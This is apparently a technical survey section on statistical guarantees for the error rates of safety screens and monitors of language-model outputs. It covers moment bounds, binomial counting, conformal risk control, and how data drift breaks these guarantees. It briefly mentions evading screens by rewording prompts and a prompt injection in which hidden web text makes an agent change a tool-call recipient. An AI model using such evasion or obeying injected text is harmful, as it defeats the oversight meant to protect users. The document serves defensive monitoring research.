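To bound the error rate of a classifier that uses an existing score, the operator needs only the score's mean and variance for each class, estimated from held-out examples. This works with any screen that returns a score, including a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. The bound doesn't make the screen better at telling the classes apart.

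Because the score is fixed in advance, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of activations. 100 unsafe examples are enough to estimate the mean score to within one standard deviation at 99% confidence, but estimating the variance still requires an assumption about the score's range or tails.

The score has to be the number that the screen compares with the threshold. If the screen scores every token, that number is the highest score in the output. The average token score is lower and usually varies less, so a false positive limit calculated from it could be far too low.

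Developers often train screens to give scores close to 0 or 1, and the bound is much tighter for such scores. Suppose a screen gives 99% of unsafe outputs a score of 1 and the remaining 1% a score of 0. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.0995, so a threshold of 0.5 lies 4.9 standard deviations below the mean. The bound is then 4.0%, four times the true miss rate, and it approaches 1% as the threshold moves towards 0.

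However, the operator gains nothing by using moments here. The mean is 0.99 only because 1% of the outputs are misses, so estimating it amounts to counting errors, which requires no worst-case inequality.

### Training a network to lower the bound

An operator could also train the screen to have a low moment bound. He, Guo and colleagues (2019) did this for image recognition in *Deep Minimax Probability Machine*. They replaced the last layer of a neural network with a minimax probability machine and trained the whole network to shrink the sum of the two classes' standard deviations while keeping their means one unit apart. At each step, they estimated the moments from a small batch of training images.

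Tests of the method used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with ten tasks each, such as telling one digit from all the others. Accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network, with an average gap of 0.31 percentage points on the photographs.

Training of this kind weakens the guarantee because it adjusts the features as well as the weights, whereas the original machine keeps the features fixed. A large enough network can move all the training examples of each class to a single point. As with a Gaussian kernel, the stated bound can then be 0% however many mistakes the network makes on new images. He and colleagues give a formula for the bound but don't report any values for it or compare it with the errors on test images.

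The objective could still be useful if the operator froze the network after training and estimated the moments on fresh outputs. The bound would then be as valid as for any other fixed score. It might also be lower than with ordinary training, which doesn't optimize for a large gap between the means relative to the spread.

He and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. When they tailored a strong attack to each network, their network still classified about 87% of the altered digits correctly, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the photographs, the accuracy of both networks fell to almost zero. Altered images, like prompts reworded to get past a screen, can have a different mean and covariance from the originals, and the moment bound then doesn't apply to them.

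### A worked case: harmful prompts

Llorente-Saguer's study contains enough figures to estimate the bound for a realistic linear probe. It covers twelve versions of small open models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The probes classify prompts rather than outputs, and the two can differ in safety because a model can refuse a harmful prompt or write something harmful in reply to an innocent-looking one. The prompts were single requests in English that nobody had disguised to evade detection. The figures are therefore an example of how well a linear probe can separate two classes, and a screen for outputs might do better or worse.

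The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, 250 of which only look harmful. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.982, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes detected 79.7% of the harmful prompts on average.

An AUROC doesn't determine the means and variances, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are D standard deviations apart. The difference between a harmful score and a harmless one is then normal with mean D and standard deviation √2, so

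AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Since Φ(2.10) is 0.982, D is 2.10 × √2 = 2.97.

The minimax threshold lies halfway between the means, 1.48 standard deviations from each. The moment bound for each error rate is 1/(1 + 1.48²), or about 31%. If the scores really are normal, each error rate is only about 7%. (Equal standard deviations are the least favourable case here. If they differ, normal scores with the same AUROC have a bound between 19% and 31%.)

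Guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 1% requires a threshold 9.95 standard deviations above the safe mean. That is 7 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, so the screen could miss every harmful prompt. A 10% limit on false positives still puts the threshold slightly above the unsafe mean, so it gives no guarantee on misses either. A 20% limit guarantees that the screen misses at most 52% of harmful prompts.

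Under the normal assumption, the probes would detect 74% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, fairly close to the 79.7% that Llorente-Saguer measured. The study also ran four published screens on the same prompts. The last two columns of the table assume normal scores with equal standard deviations.

| Screen | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Predicted from the AUROC | Moment bound for each error |
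|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% | 24% |
| Linear probes (average) | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% | 31% |
| Latent Guard (also uses activations) | 0.959 | 57.6% | 55% | 40% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% | 46% |

The prediction is much too high for ShieldGemma, so its scores can't be normally distributed with equal spread. Llorente-Saguer found that ShieldGemma did worst when the harmless prompts looked harmful. These prompts probably form a second group of high-scoring safe examples, which makes it dangerous to assume a normal distribution. For WildGuard, the assumption gives a bound of 19%, even though WildGuard detected almost everything in this test. Its bound could be much lower on a scale where most scores are close to 0 or 1.

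These figures don't allow for sampling error. A 1% false positive rate on 750 harmless prompts means seven or eight false alarms, so a few prompts determine the threshold. For one of the twelve models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 45.5% to 84%. If an operator estimated the two means from samples of this size and allowed for error in each at 99% confidence, the bound would rise from 31% to about 45%, even without allowing for error in the variances.

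A good bound can also result from how the examples were collected. In the original data, every prompt in the largest harmful collection ended with a full stop, while the ordinary harmless prompts mostly had no final punctuation. A rule that looked only at the last character reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting the probes. If it had stayed in, a moment-based classifier could have used it to get low bounds on both error rates, and those bounds would not have held on real traffic.

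### Sending uncertain outputs to review

An operator who can't meet both limits with one threshold can use two. The screen releases outputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The upper threshold must be the required distance above the safe mean, which limits how many safe outputs the screen blocks automatically. The lower threshold must be the required distance below the unsafe mean, which limits how many unsafe outputs the screen releases automatically.

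This makes any pair of limits achievable, but it requires more reviewing. The table continues the example with means 2.97 standard deviations apart. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the mean score of safe outputs, and the last column assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Limit on each automatic error | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Share of each class sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
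| 20% | 0.97 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10% | −0.03 | 3.00 | 51% |
| 5% | −1.39 | 4.36 | 92% |
| 1% | −6.98 | 9.95 | Practically 100% |

With limits of 10%, the lower threshold is almost exactly at the safe mean, so about half of all safe outputs go to review. If a product had a million outputs, 100 of them unsafe, people would have to read about 510,000. With limits of 1%, they would have to read nearly all of them.

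The error limits apply only to automatic decisions, so reviewers' mistakes add to the errors. The method also doesn't guarantee anything about the reviewers' workload. With limits of 10%, some distributions with the same means and variances put nearly every safe output between the two thresholds.

Stronger assumptions narrow the band. If the scores in each class have a single peak, the share sent to review at limits of 10% falls from 51% to about 10%. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the limits can be lowered to 1%, with about 53% sent to review. If the operator assumes the scores are normally distributed, about 25% go to review at limits of 1%.

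### Separate limits for each kind of harm

"Unsafe" covers very different texts, such as instructions for a weapon, malicious code and encouragement of self-harm. If the overall false negative rate is limited to e, the miss rate for a kind of harm that makes up a share w of the unsafe outputs can be as high as e/w. With a limit of 10%, the screen can miss every output that encourages self-harm if these make up a tenth of the unsafe outputs.

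The probes in Llorente-Saguer's study did noticeably better on prompts from AdvBench, the collection that supplied their training prompts and 55% of the harmful test prompts. The average AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones was 0.992 for AdvBench and about 0.96 for the other two collections. Under the same normal assumption, the moment bounds are about 26% for AdvBench and 39% for the others. This comparison is between collections, but the same gap could arise between kinds of harm.

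The programs described earlier can handle several kinds of harm at once, with one condition for each:

θᵀμₖ − t ≥ κ(eₖ) √(θᵀΣₖθ), for every kind k.

Here μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of kind k, and eₖ is the limit on its miss rate. The problem remains convex, and the operator can set a stricter limit for weapons than for insults.

Splitting the unsafe class by kind of harm can also lower the bound. Suppose safe scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two equally common kinds of harm have means of 8 and 14, each with standard deviation 1. The combined unsafe class has mean 11 and standard deviation 3.16, because the distance between the two kinds adds to the variance. At a threshold of 4.36, the bound on misses is 18.5% for the combined class. The separate bounds are 7.0% and 1.1%, which average 4.0%. This average can never exceed the combined bound, because mixing the worst-case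 distributions for the separate kinds gives a distribution with the combined mean and variance, to which the combined bound applies.

Finding enough examples is difficult. Certifying a 1% miss rate for one kind of unsafe output takes about 300 examples at 95% confidence, unless the operator makes assumptions about the tails. Certifying that rate for eight kinds, with 95% confidence that all eight limits hold, takes about 505 examples of each, or roughly 4,000 in total. For some kinds, such as working weapon designs, an operator may be unable or unwilling to collect that many.

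A single flat boundary may also fail to separate every kind of unsafe output from the safe ones. The operator can then train one classifier per kind and flag an output if any of them does, but the false positives add up. To keep the total below 5% with eight classifiers, each needs a limit of 0.625%, which raises the required distance from 4.36 standard deviations to 12.6.

### A guarantee from labelled answers

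*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses chance constraints to limit harmful outputs, but it counts errors on labelled data instead of using means and covariances. In the paper's language experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters writes 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and a smaller classifier labels each one harmful or harmless. The system may release a candidate only if the estimated chance that it is harmful, given its label, is below a limit the user chooses. If no candidate qualifies, the system gives a fixed refusal.

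The system estimates this chance from a set of 688,908 labelled test cases. It counts how often the classifier mislabels harmful and harmless answers, which gives a false negative rate β and a false positive rate α. The user supplies π, the share of answers that are harmful, and Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | labelled harmless) = πβ / [ πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α) ].

The same test cases also train the classifier, so the plain counts would make it look more accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues correct for this by allowing the classifier's raw outputs to be off by up to a distance ξ. A harmful answer counts as missed if any shift within that distance would change its label to harmless. A harmless answer counts as correctly labelled only if no such shift would change its label.

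The true rates provably lie within these pessimistic counts if similar inputs give similar classifier outputs and the test cases cover the real distribution densely enough for the chosen ξ. In the language experiment, ξ was a constant divided by the number of test cases, so it was 2.5 for the full set. The guarantee depends on whether this value is large enough.

Kim and colleagues report that the share of harmful answers stayed below the chosen limits. The system also balanced helpfulness and safety better than the same language model without the extra layer. A simpler method is to discard every answer that a conventionally trained classifier labels harmful. The system beat one version of this method and performed about as well as another.

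However, a 7-billion-parameter model from earlier research, rather than a person, labelled both the test cases and the answers in the final evaluation as harmful or not. The result therefore shows only that the system rarely releases answers that this model labels harmful. Any harm the model fails to detect is missing from both sets of labels.

The guarantee concerns the share of released answers that are harmful, so it also depends on the user's value of π. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If the user assumes that 1% of all answers are harmful, the estimated share of released answers that are harmful is 0.05%. If 10% of all answers are actually harmful, the true share is 0.55%, about eleven times the estimate.

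Kim and colleagues prove that when the same data is used for training and testing, the number of test cases needed to keep both error rates below α (here a limit on both) is at most Aα^(−2n), where A is a constant and n is the number of dimensions of the input. With only 10 dimensions, halving α multiplies this upper limit by about a million, and text has far more than 10. The number actually needed may be much smaller, so the formula gives an operator little help in planning how much data to collect. The method's most impressive result comes from a simulated robot, where labels cost nothing. With 10 million test cases, the robot had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, against 1,000 to 3,000 for a standard method that performed the task equally well.

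### Verifying the last layer of a screen

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) take an approach closer to the moment bound in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three classifiers from existing language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B) and tried to prove that each flags everything in a region of harmful content. They work with the activations just before the final layer, which is in effect a linear probe, so their proofs cover only that final layer and they take the rest of the network as given.

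The regions were built from the activations of 10,000 toxic statements in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset. The simplest region is a box around these points, rotated to fit them tightly. The classifier's weighted sum is always lowest at a corner of the box, and a short formula gives that lowest value. If it is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

Every attempt failed for all three classifiers, because both a single large box and a set of smaller ones contained points that the classifier would let through. This was expected, since some of the toxic statements used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a missed example can't pass the test. Passing the test also wouldn't have guaranteed that the classifier catches new harmful text, which can fall outside the box. For Llama, the single box contained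 only 23% of the harmful statements that Kezins and colleagues had held out.

The paper's other method fits one or more normal distributions to the harmful activations. A weighted sum of jointly normal activations is also normal, so its mean and variance give the share of harmful content that scores above the threshold. The moment approach also uses the mean and variance, but it assumes the worst-case distribution instead of a normal one. The table compares these calculated shares with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless statements. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

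| Classifier | Threshold | Calculated share caught | Measured share caught | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

The calculated shares are poor estimates of the measured ones, so the fitted distributions don't describe the activations well. The calculated shares were too low for BERT and Llama at the higher thresholds. For GPT-2 at 0.37, the calculated share was higher than the measured one, but with only 100 statements, the difference could be due to chance. BERT's perfect result at the lower threshold has little practical value because the classifier also flags 59% of harmless statements. Kezins and colleagues certify only the share of harmful content caught, so their method doesn't limit false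 positives.

BERT's result comes from a single normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, so it can be converted into a worst-case bound. A calculated share of 55% means that the threshold is only 0.13 standard deviations below the mean of the harmful class. Without the normal assumption, the moment bound at that distance only guarantees that no more than 98% of harmful outputs are missed.

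Kezins and colleagues had too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix for Llama, the largest model, so they treated its activations as uncorrelated. This assumption can make the calculated variance of the weighted sum too high or too low. They also point out that the method gives no certificate for kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 statements. Since the statements were all examples of toxicity, even a perfect result would not have covered instructions for weapons or self-harm.

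## Guarantees from counting errors on held-out outputs

To get a guarantee from labelled examples, an operator fixes the score, runs the screen on held-out outputs and counts the mistakes. The operator then uses probability theory to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from that count. This works for any score and any distribution of scores, so it doesn't require a mean, a variance or a fitted distribution.

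### The exact binomial limit

Suppose the threshold is already fixed and the true miss rate is p. If an operator draws n unsafe examples independently from the outputs the screen will face, the chance that the classifier misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% when n is 299. An operator who tests 299 unsafe examples without a miss can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 examples without a miss.

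In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published the version for samples that contain mistakes. If the screen makes k mistakes on n examples, the upper limit is the error rate U at which the chance of k or fewer mistakes is exactly δ:

Σ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Whatever the true rate is, U is at least that high with probability at least 1 − δ. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) relies on this guarantee. A limit of 1% can still be reached after a few misses, but it takes more examples.

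| Misses found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | 1,049 |

General-purpose inequalities can replace the exact calculation, but they need more examples. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 error-free examples for the same 1% limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three bounds on 716 combinations of model, task and settings, where the system may decline to answer. At strict error limits, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, Bernstein's 72 and a third method 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the test data, so certifying fewer combinations with Hoeffding's inequality prevented no violations there.

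The exact limit assumes that the examples are independent. Ten answers from one conversation provide less information than ten answers from ten conversations, so counting the first ten as independent examples makes the limit too low.

Unsafe examples also take far more labelling to collect than safe ones. Nearly every output in real traffic is safe, so a few hundred random outputs are enough to certify a false positive rate of 1%. If 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 299 unsafe ones by random sampling requires labelling about 3 million outputs. If developers test on constructed attempts instead, the limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind.

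### Choosing the threshold with a stated confidence

Operators usually want to use the data to set the threshold as well. If they take the lowest threshold that flags no more than the permitted share of held-out safe examples, the true error rate exceeds the limit about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, with two normally distributed classes and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

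Their remedy is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. It is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who treated hypothesis tests this way. The operator sorts the scores of n held-out safe examples from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the k-th score, so that the screen flags anything higher. To do this, the operator must work out how large k has to be.

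Let e be the limit on the false positive rate, and let q be the score that a share e of all safe outputs exceed. The threshold breaks the limit only if it lies below q. For the k-th lowest score to lie below q, at least k of the n scores must do so, and each does with probability 1 − e. The chance of a broken limit is therefore at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − e)ʲ eⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

The rule takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. With 1,000 safe examples, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, k is 996, so only 4 of the held-out examples may score above the threshold. Applying the 1% limit directly to the sample would allow 10. With 10,000 examples, the rule allows 83 instead of 100, so the safety margin shrinks as a share of the sample as the sample grows.

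The highest threshold this method can choose is the largest held-out score, where v(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if that score can't meet the requirement, no lower one can. The minimum sample is again 299 examples for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, and 59 for a 5% limit. To limit misses, the operator applies the same rule to unsafe examples, counting from the other end.

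The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the score is. Tong and colleagues note that more training data doesn't affect control of the error rate the guarantee limits, but does lower the other error rate.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, uses a simpler argument. If n held-out safe outputs and one new safe output are exchangeable, and no scores are tied, the new output's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. If m of the held-out scores lie above the threshold, the screen flags the new output with probability (m + 1)/(n + 1). The operator picks the lowest threshold for which this probability is at most e.

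*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from yes-or-no mistakes to other losses, such as the share of a tumour that an image classifier misses. The loss must be bounded and must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Without the second condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. A screen that flags or passes whole outputs meets both conditions, and the method then reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

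This guarantee is an average over possible draws of both the calibration data (the held-out examples that set the threshold) and the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. An operator who draws one calibration sample, sets one threshold and screens a million outputs gets a single false positive rate, which may be above the limit. The table shows how often this happens with 1,000 held-out safe examples and a limit of 1%, if no two scores are equal.

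| Rule | Held-out examples allowed above the threshold | What the rule guarantees | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the observed rate | 10 | Nothing | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | At most 1% on average over samples | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson | 4 | At most 1% with 95% confidence | 2.9% |

In the tumour example, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the average was within the limit but many individual splits exceeded it.

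In return, the conformal rule needs fewer examples. With n safe examples, the smallest error limit it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so 99 are enough for a 1% limit. The rule is also only slightly stricter than necessary, because for continuous scores its average error rate is within about 1/(n + 1) of the limit. An average guarantee suits an operator who recalibrates many screens and cares about the total number of mistakes. For a single screen that stays in use to block weapon instructions, a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence is worth the extra examples.

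### Recent uses on language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) tests both kinds of guarantee on text that a model is still writing. After every step, a second model estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor stops the output the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. One version sets the threshold by conformal risk control (CRC), and the other sets it so that the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence. A safe output counts as a false alarm if the estimate falls below the threshold at any step. The limit on false alarms therefore applies to whole outputs, which avoids the problem of small chances of a false alarm at each step adding up.

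They compared these monitors with e-valuator, a more complex method that tests the whole history of scores. Both of their monitors met their guarantees, but one version of e-valuator exceeded its limit at the two strictest settings on one model. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news report on the work, gives approximate figures for a false alarm limit of 20%. In the mathematics rows, "unsafe" means the solution is wrong.

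| Test | Unsafe outputs detected: CRC | Detected: e-valuator | Point at which CRC stops the output | Point at which e-valuator stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful single answers) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (conversations) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

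The CRC monitor's 32% on the last data set is poor, since stopping conversations at random would catch 20% at the same false alarm rate. The score came from Llama Guard, which was not trained for this task, while the FineHarm score came from a model trained on that data set. The comparison of stopping points is also less favourable to CRC than it looks, because each monitor's average covers only the outputs it caught. The e-valuator may stop later partly because it catches conversations that turn harmful late.

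A 20% false alarm rate is also hundreds of times the rate that commercial screens aim for. These results show that the calibration works, but they give little indication of how many unsafe outputs a classifier would catch at a false alarm rate such as 0.1%.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter limit of 1% to a related problem, filtering phishing and spam. They asked language models to score emails from 0 to 1, used the conformal rule to set thresholds from 2,000 legitimate emails, and tested the thresholds on 7,991 others. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, thresholds set in three ordinary ways all flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The conformal threshold flagged only 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

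Sampling error can't explain the 4.0% false positive rate, because a threshold with that rate would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails used for tuning, and the target allowed only 17. Tied scores are a more likely cause. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so a threshold at the intended rank can flag a large group of emails with the same score. The conformal rule excludes the whole group if flagging it would exceed the limit. With GPT-4o, which gave 10 different scores, the rule produced a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of only 56.4%. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o gave 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

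*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to tool calls, the structured commands with which a model sends an email or makes a payment. Hidden text on a web page can trick the model into changing the recipient. Recipients and other fields with the "target" role make up only about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on tampering averaged over all fields could allow tampering in about 8% of target fields. The paper therefore sets a separate threshold and limit for each role.

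Their main rule guarantees each role's limit on average, and a second rule uses the exact binomial limit to guarantee all the limits together with a chosen confidence. They had 145 to 531 target fields per model, which is enough for an average guarantee of 1%, but a 1% guarantee with 95% confidence requires at least 299. All six models together supplied only about 91 fields for passwords and other credentials, which supports a limit of about 3%. The researchers pooled these fields with other high-risk roles, so the 1% guarantee covers the group but not credentials alone.

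The system let through tampering in at most 0.3% of target fields when it used a score that a real deployment could compute and a limit of 2%. The denominator includes fields that nobody attacked, so this figure is not a false negative rate, and it would fall if attacks became rarer. The defence also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed on recorded runs, from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected every flagged command and to 25.2% when it restored flagged fields to trusted values.

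*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to set a threshold for when a more cautious model or a human expert takes over from the main model. This keeps the long-run frequency of harmful or wrong answers below a set limit on average. The method needs no access to either model's weights, and at the same cost it was more accurate than switching between the models at random.

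Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, send a question to a cheap model when a simple classifier predicts that the cheap model will not fail, and otherwise to a model that costs 24.5 times as much. They use the exact binomial limit to bound, at a chosen confidence level, how often the cheap model fails on the questions it receives. Failure rates stayed within tolerances from 5% to 50%, while a threshold tuned in the ordinary way exceeded the tolerance on one of two benchmarks.

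However, the exact limit covers a single threshold fixed in advance. Searching for the lowest threshold that passes is harmless for a false positive rate, which can only fall as the threshold rises. But the failure rate among routed questions can move in either direction, so searching many thresholds can make the true confidence lower than the stated confidence. This failure rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The same is true in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), where a language model grades answers but may decline to give a verdict, and the guarantee limits errors among the verdicts it gives.

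| Work | Rate with a limit | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | False alarms or misses, per output | Average, or chosen confidence |
| Bista and colleagues | False positives | Average |
| Rahman and colleagues | Tampered fields allowed, per role | Average, or chosen confidence |
| Overman and Bayati | Harmful or wrong answers | Average |
| Uddin and Bauer | Failures among routed questions | Chosen confidence |
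| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Errors among verdicts given | Chosen confidence |

### Why one limit is easy and two are not

A screen can meet a limit on one error rate with any score, even a useless one. If it scored outputs at random, the order-statistic rule would still give a threshold that flags at most 1% of safe outputs, but the screen would catch only about 1% of unsafe ones.

Whether one threshold can meet both limits depends on how much the two classes' scores overlap, which calibration can't change. The GPT-2 classifier that Kezins and colleagues trained has an AUROC of only 0.82, which helps explain why its lower threshold flagged most of the harmless test statements as well as all the harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues, who limited misses instead of false alarms, also found this trade-off: the miss rate stayed under control, but the false alarm rate was high at strict limits.

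Tong and colleagues give an example in which the serious class is rare. They predicted the start of state-led mass killings from 6,365 records, only 60 of which were positive. With their best classifier, they suggest a 20% limit on missed killings, at 90% confidence, if researchers can tolerate false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. A stricter limit on misses would have meant more false alarms.

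An operator who needs guarantees on both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate can set the threshold with one class and test it on the other. For 95% confidence overall, each guarantee can have a 2.5% chance of failing. To limit the false-alarm rate to 1% with 1,000 safe examples, the operator can let at most 3 of them score above the threshold. If the screen then misses 100 of 500 held-out unsafe examples, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 24%. The exact binomial limit applies because the unsafe examples were not used to set the threshold. If 24% is too high, the operator needs a better score, since more labels can lower the limit only towards the true miss rate.

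### Comparison with the moment bound

Both methods can bound the error rate of the same fixed score. The table assumes that the data don't change and that the operator wants a false positive rate of at most 1%. The last row shows roughly where each method puts the threshold if safe scores are normally distributed, though neither method requires knowing that they are.

| | Counting, 95% confidence | Counting, on average | Moment bound |
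|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Independent examples from the same distribution as future outputs | Exchangeable examples | Correct mean and variance |
| Fewest labelled safe examples | 299 | 99 | None if the moments are known, otherwise at least 299 for 95% confidence |
| Threshold with 1,000 examples, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.6 | 2.3 | 9.95 with exact moments |

At 2.6 standard deviations, the moment bound guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 13%, while the count certifies 1%. The moment bound is looser because it must hold even if a cluster of safe outputs lies just above the threshold. The count uses the held-out scores to rule out a cluster large enough to push the rate above 1%. If there is such a cluster, the order-statistic rule will usually place the threshold above it. Under the normal assumption used earlier, the counting threshold for the probes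 with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, while the moment threshold would catch almost none.

The gap grows at stricter limits. To certify a false positive rate of 0.05%, an operator needs 5,990 safe outputs without a false alarm. The moment bound still requires a margin of 44.7 standard deviations, no matter how many examples the operator has.

Estimating the moments takes at least as many labels as counting errors, so an operator with labelled examples and a fixed score has little reason to use the moment bound.

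It is more useful when the examples are unavailable. A company that can't release its customers' conversations could publish the mean and covariance of the activations for each class. Anyone could then bound the error rates of every linear screen on those activations, at every threshold. Published error counts would cover only the screens and thresholds the company had tested.

The moment bound also makes it easier to design a classifier. The number of mistakes jumps as the weights change, so the weights that make the fewest mistakes are hard to find. The moment bound avoids this problem because its conditions are convex. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2018) instead makes the counting approach convex by replacing each mistake with a smooth or piecewise-linear penalty. Its method combines existing classifiers so that the false positive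 rate stays below its limit with a chosen confidence and the miss rate is close to the lowest possible.

Their guarantee needs a large safety margin because it must hold for every combination the solver might choose. With only two classifiers, 95% confidence and the hinge loss (a standard penalty), the margin is about 11.8/√n for n safe examples, so a limit of 1% requires at least about 1.4 million of them. Exact moments would give a guarantee for every set of weights at once, without this margin.

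Neither method assumes that the distribution has a particular shape, but if the shape changed while the mean and variance stayed the same, only the moment bound's guarantee would still hold.

An operator can also combine the two methods by choosing the weights with the convex program and then setting the threshold with the order-statistic rule on fresh examples. The guarantee then depends only on the count, so errors in the estimated moments don't invalidate the stated limit, though they can make the screen miss more unsafe outputs.

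## How the guarantee fails when the data change

All the limits so far apply only to outputs that resemble the ones the operator sampled. But a screen may stay in use for months after the sampling, and the users, the rules and the screened model can change in that time.

### Stationary and independent data

A stream of outputs is stationary if the joint distribution of any fixed number of consecutive outputs doesn't change over time. Outputs are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others.

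Neither independence nor stationarity implies the other. Outputs that each come from a different, unconnected user are independent, but they aren't stationary if the share of chemistry questions rises each autumn. If users never change their habits but each one asks ten related questions in a row, the outputs can be stationary but aren't independent.

Dependence between outputs mainly affects the estimates of the mean and variance. If these are exactly right, the moment bound holds for each output even when the outputs are related. The operator can deal with dependence by collecting more examples or by sampling one answer per conversation. However, when the data aren't stationary, more examples from the past don't solve the problem.

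Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that classical learning theory assumes all examples come from one distribution. They define drift as a change in this distribution over time and distinguish two kinds. Real drift changes the probability that a given input belongs to each class, while virtual drift changes only how common different inputs are.

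To judge whether an error guarantee survives a change in the data, it is more useful to ask which numbers in the bound the change alters than whether the drift is real or virtual. The type of drift doesn't settle the question. If every text has a fixed label, a doubling of weapon requests and a surge in chemistry homework are both virtual drift, but only the surge in homework can raise the false positive rate.

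### What each change alters

The moment bound for each class, 1/(1 + d²), depends only on d, the number of standard deviations between the class mean and the threshold. If a change in the data reduces d, the stated limit is too low.

| Change | What it alters | Does the moment bound still hold? | Does a limit from counting still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shape of the score distribution | Nothing in the bound | Yes | Not necessarily |
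| The share of outputs that are unsafe | Neither class distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Scores move towards the threshold | A class mean | No | Not necessarily |
| Scores spread out | A class standard deviation | No | Not necessarily |
| A new kind of unsafe output | Mean and standard deviation of the unsafe class | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| An update to the screened model | Means and standard deviations of both classes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
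| A new definition of "unsafe" | Which outputs belong to each class | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

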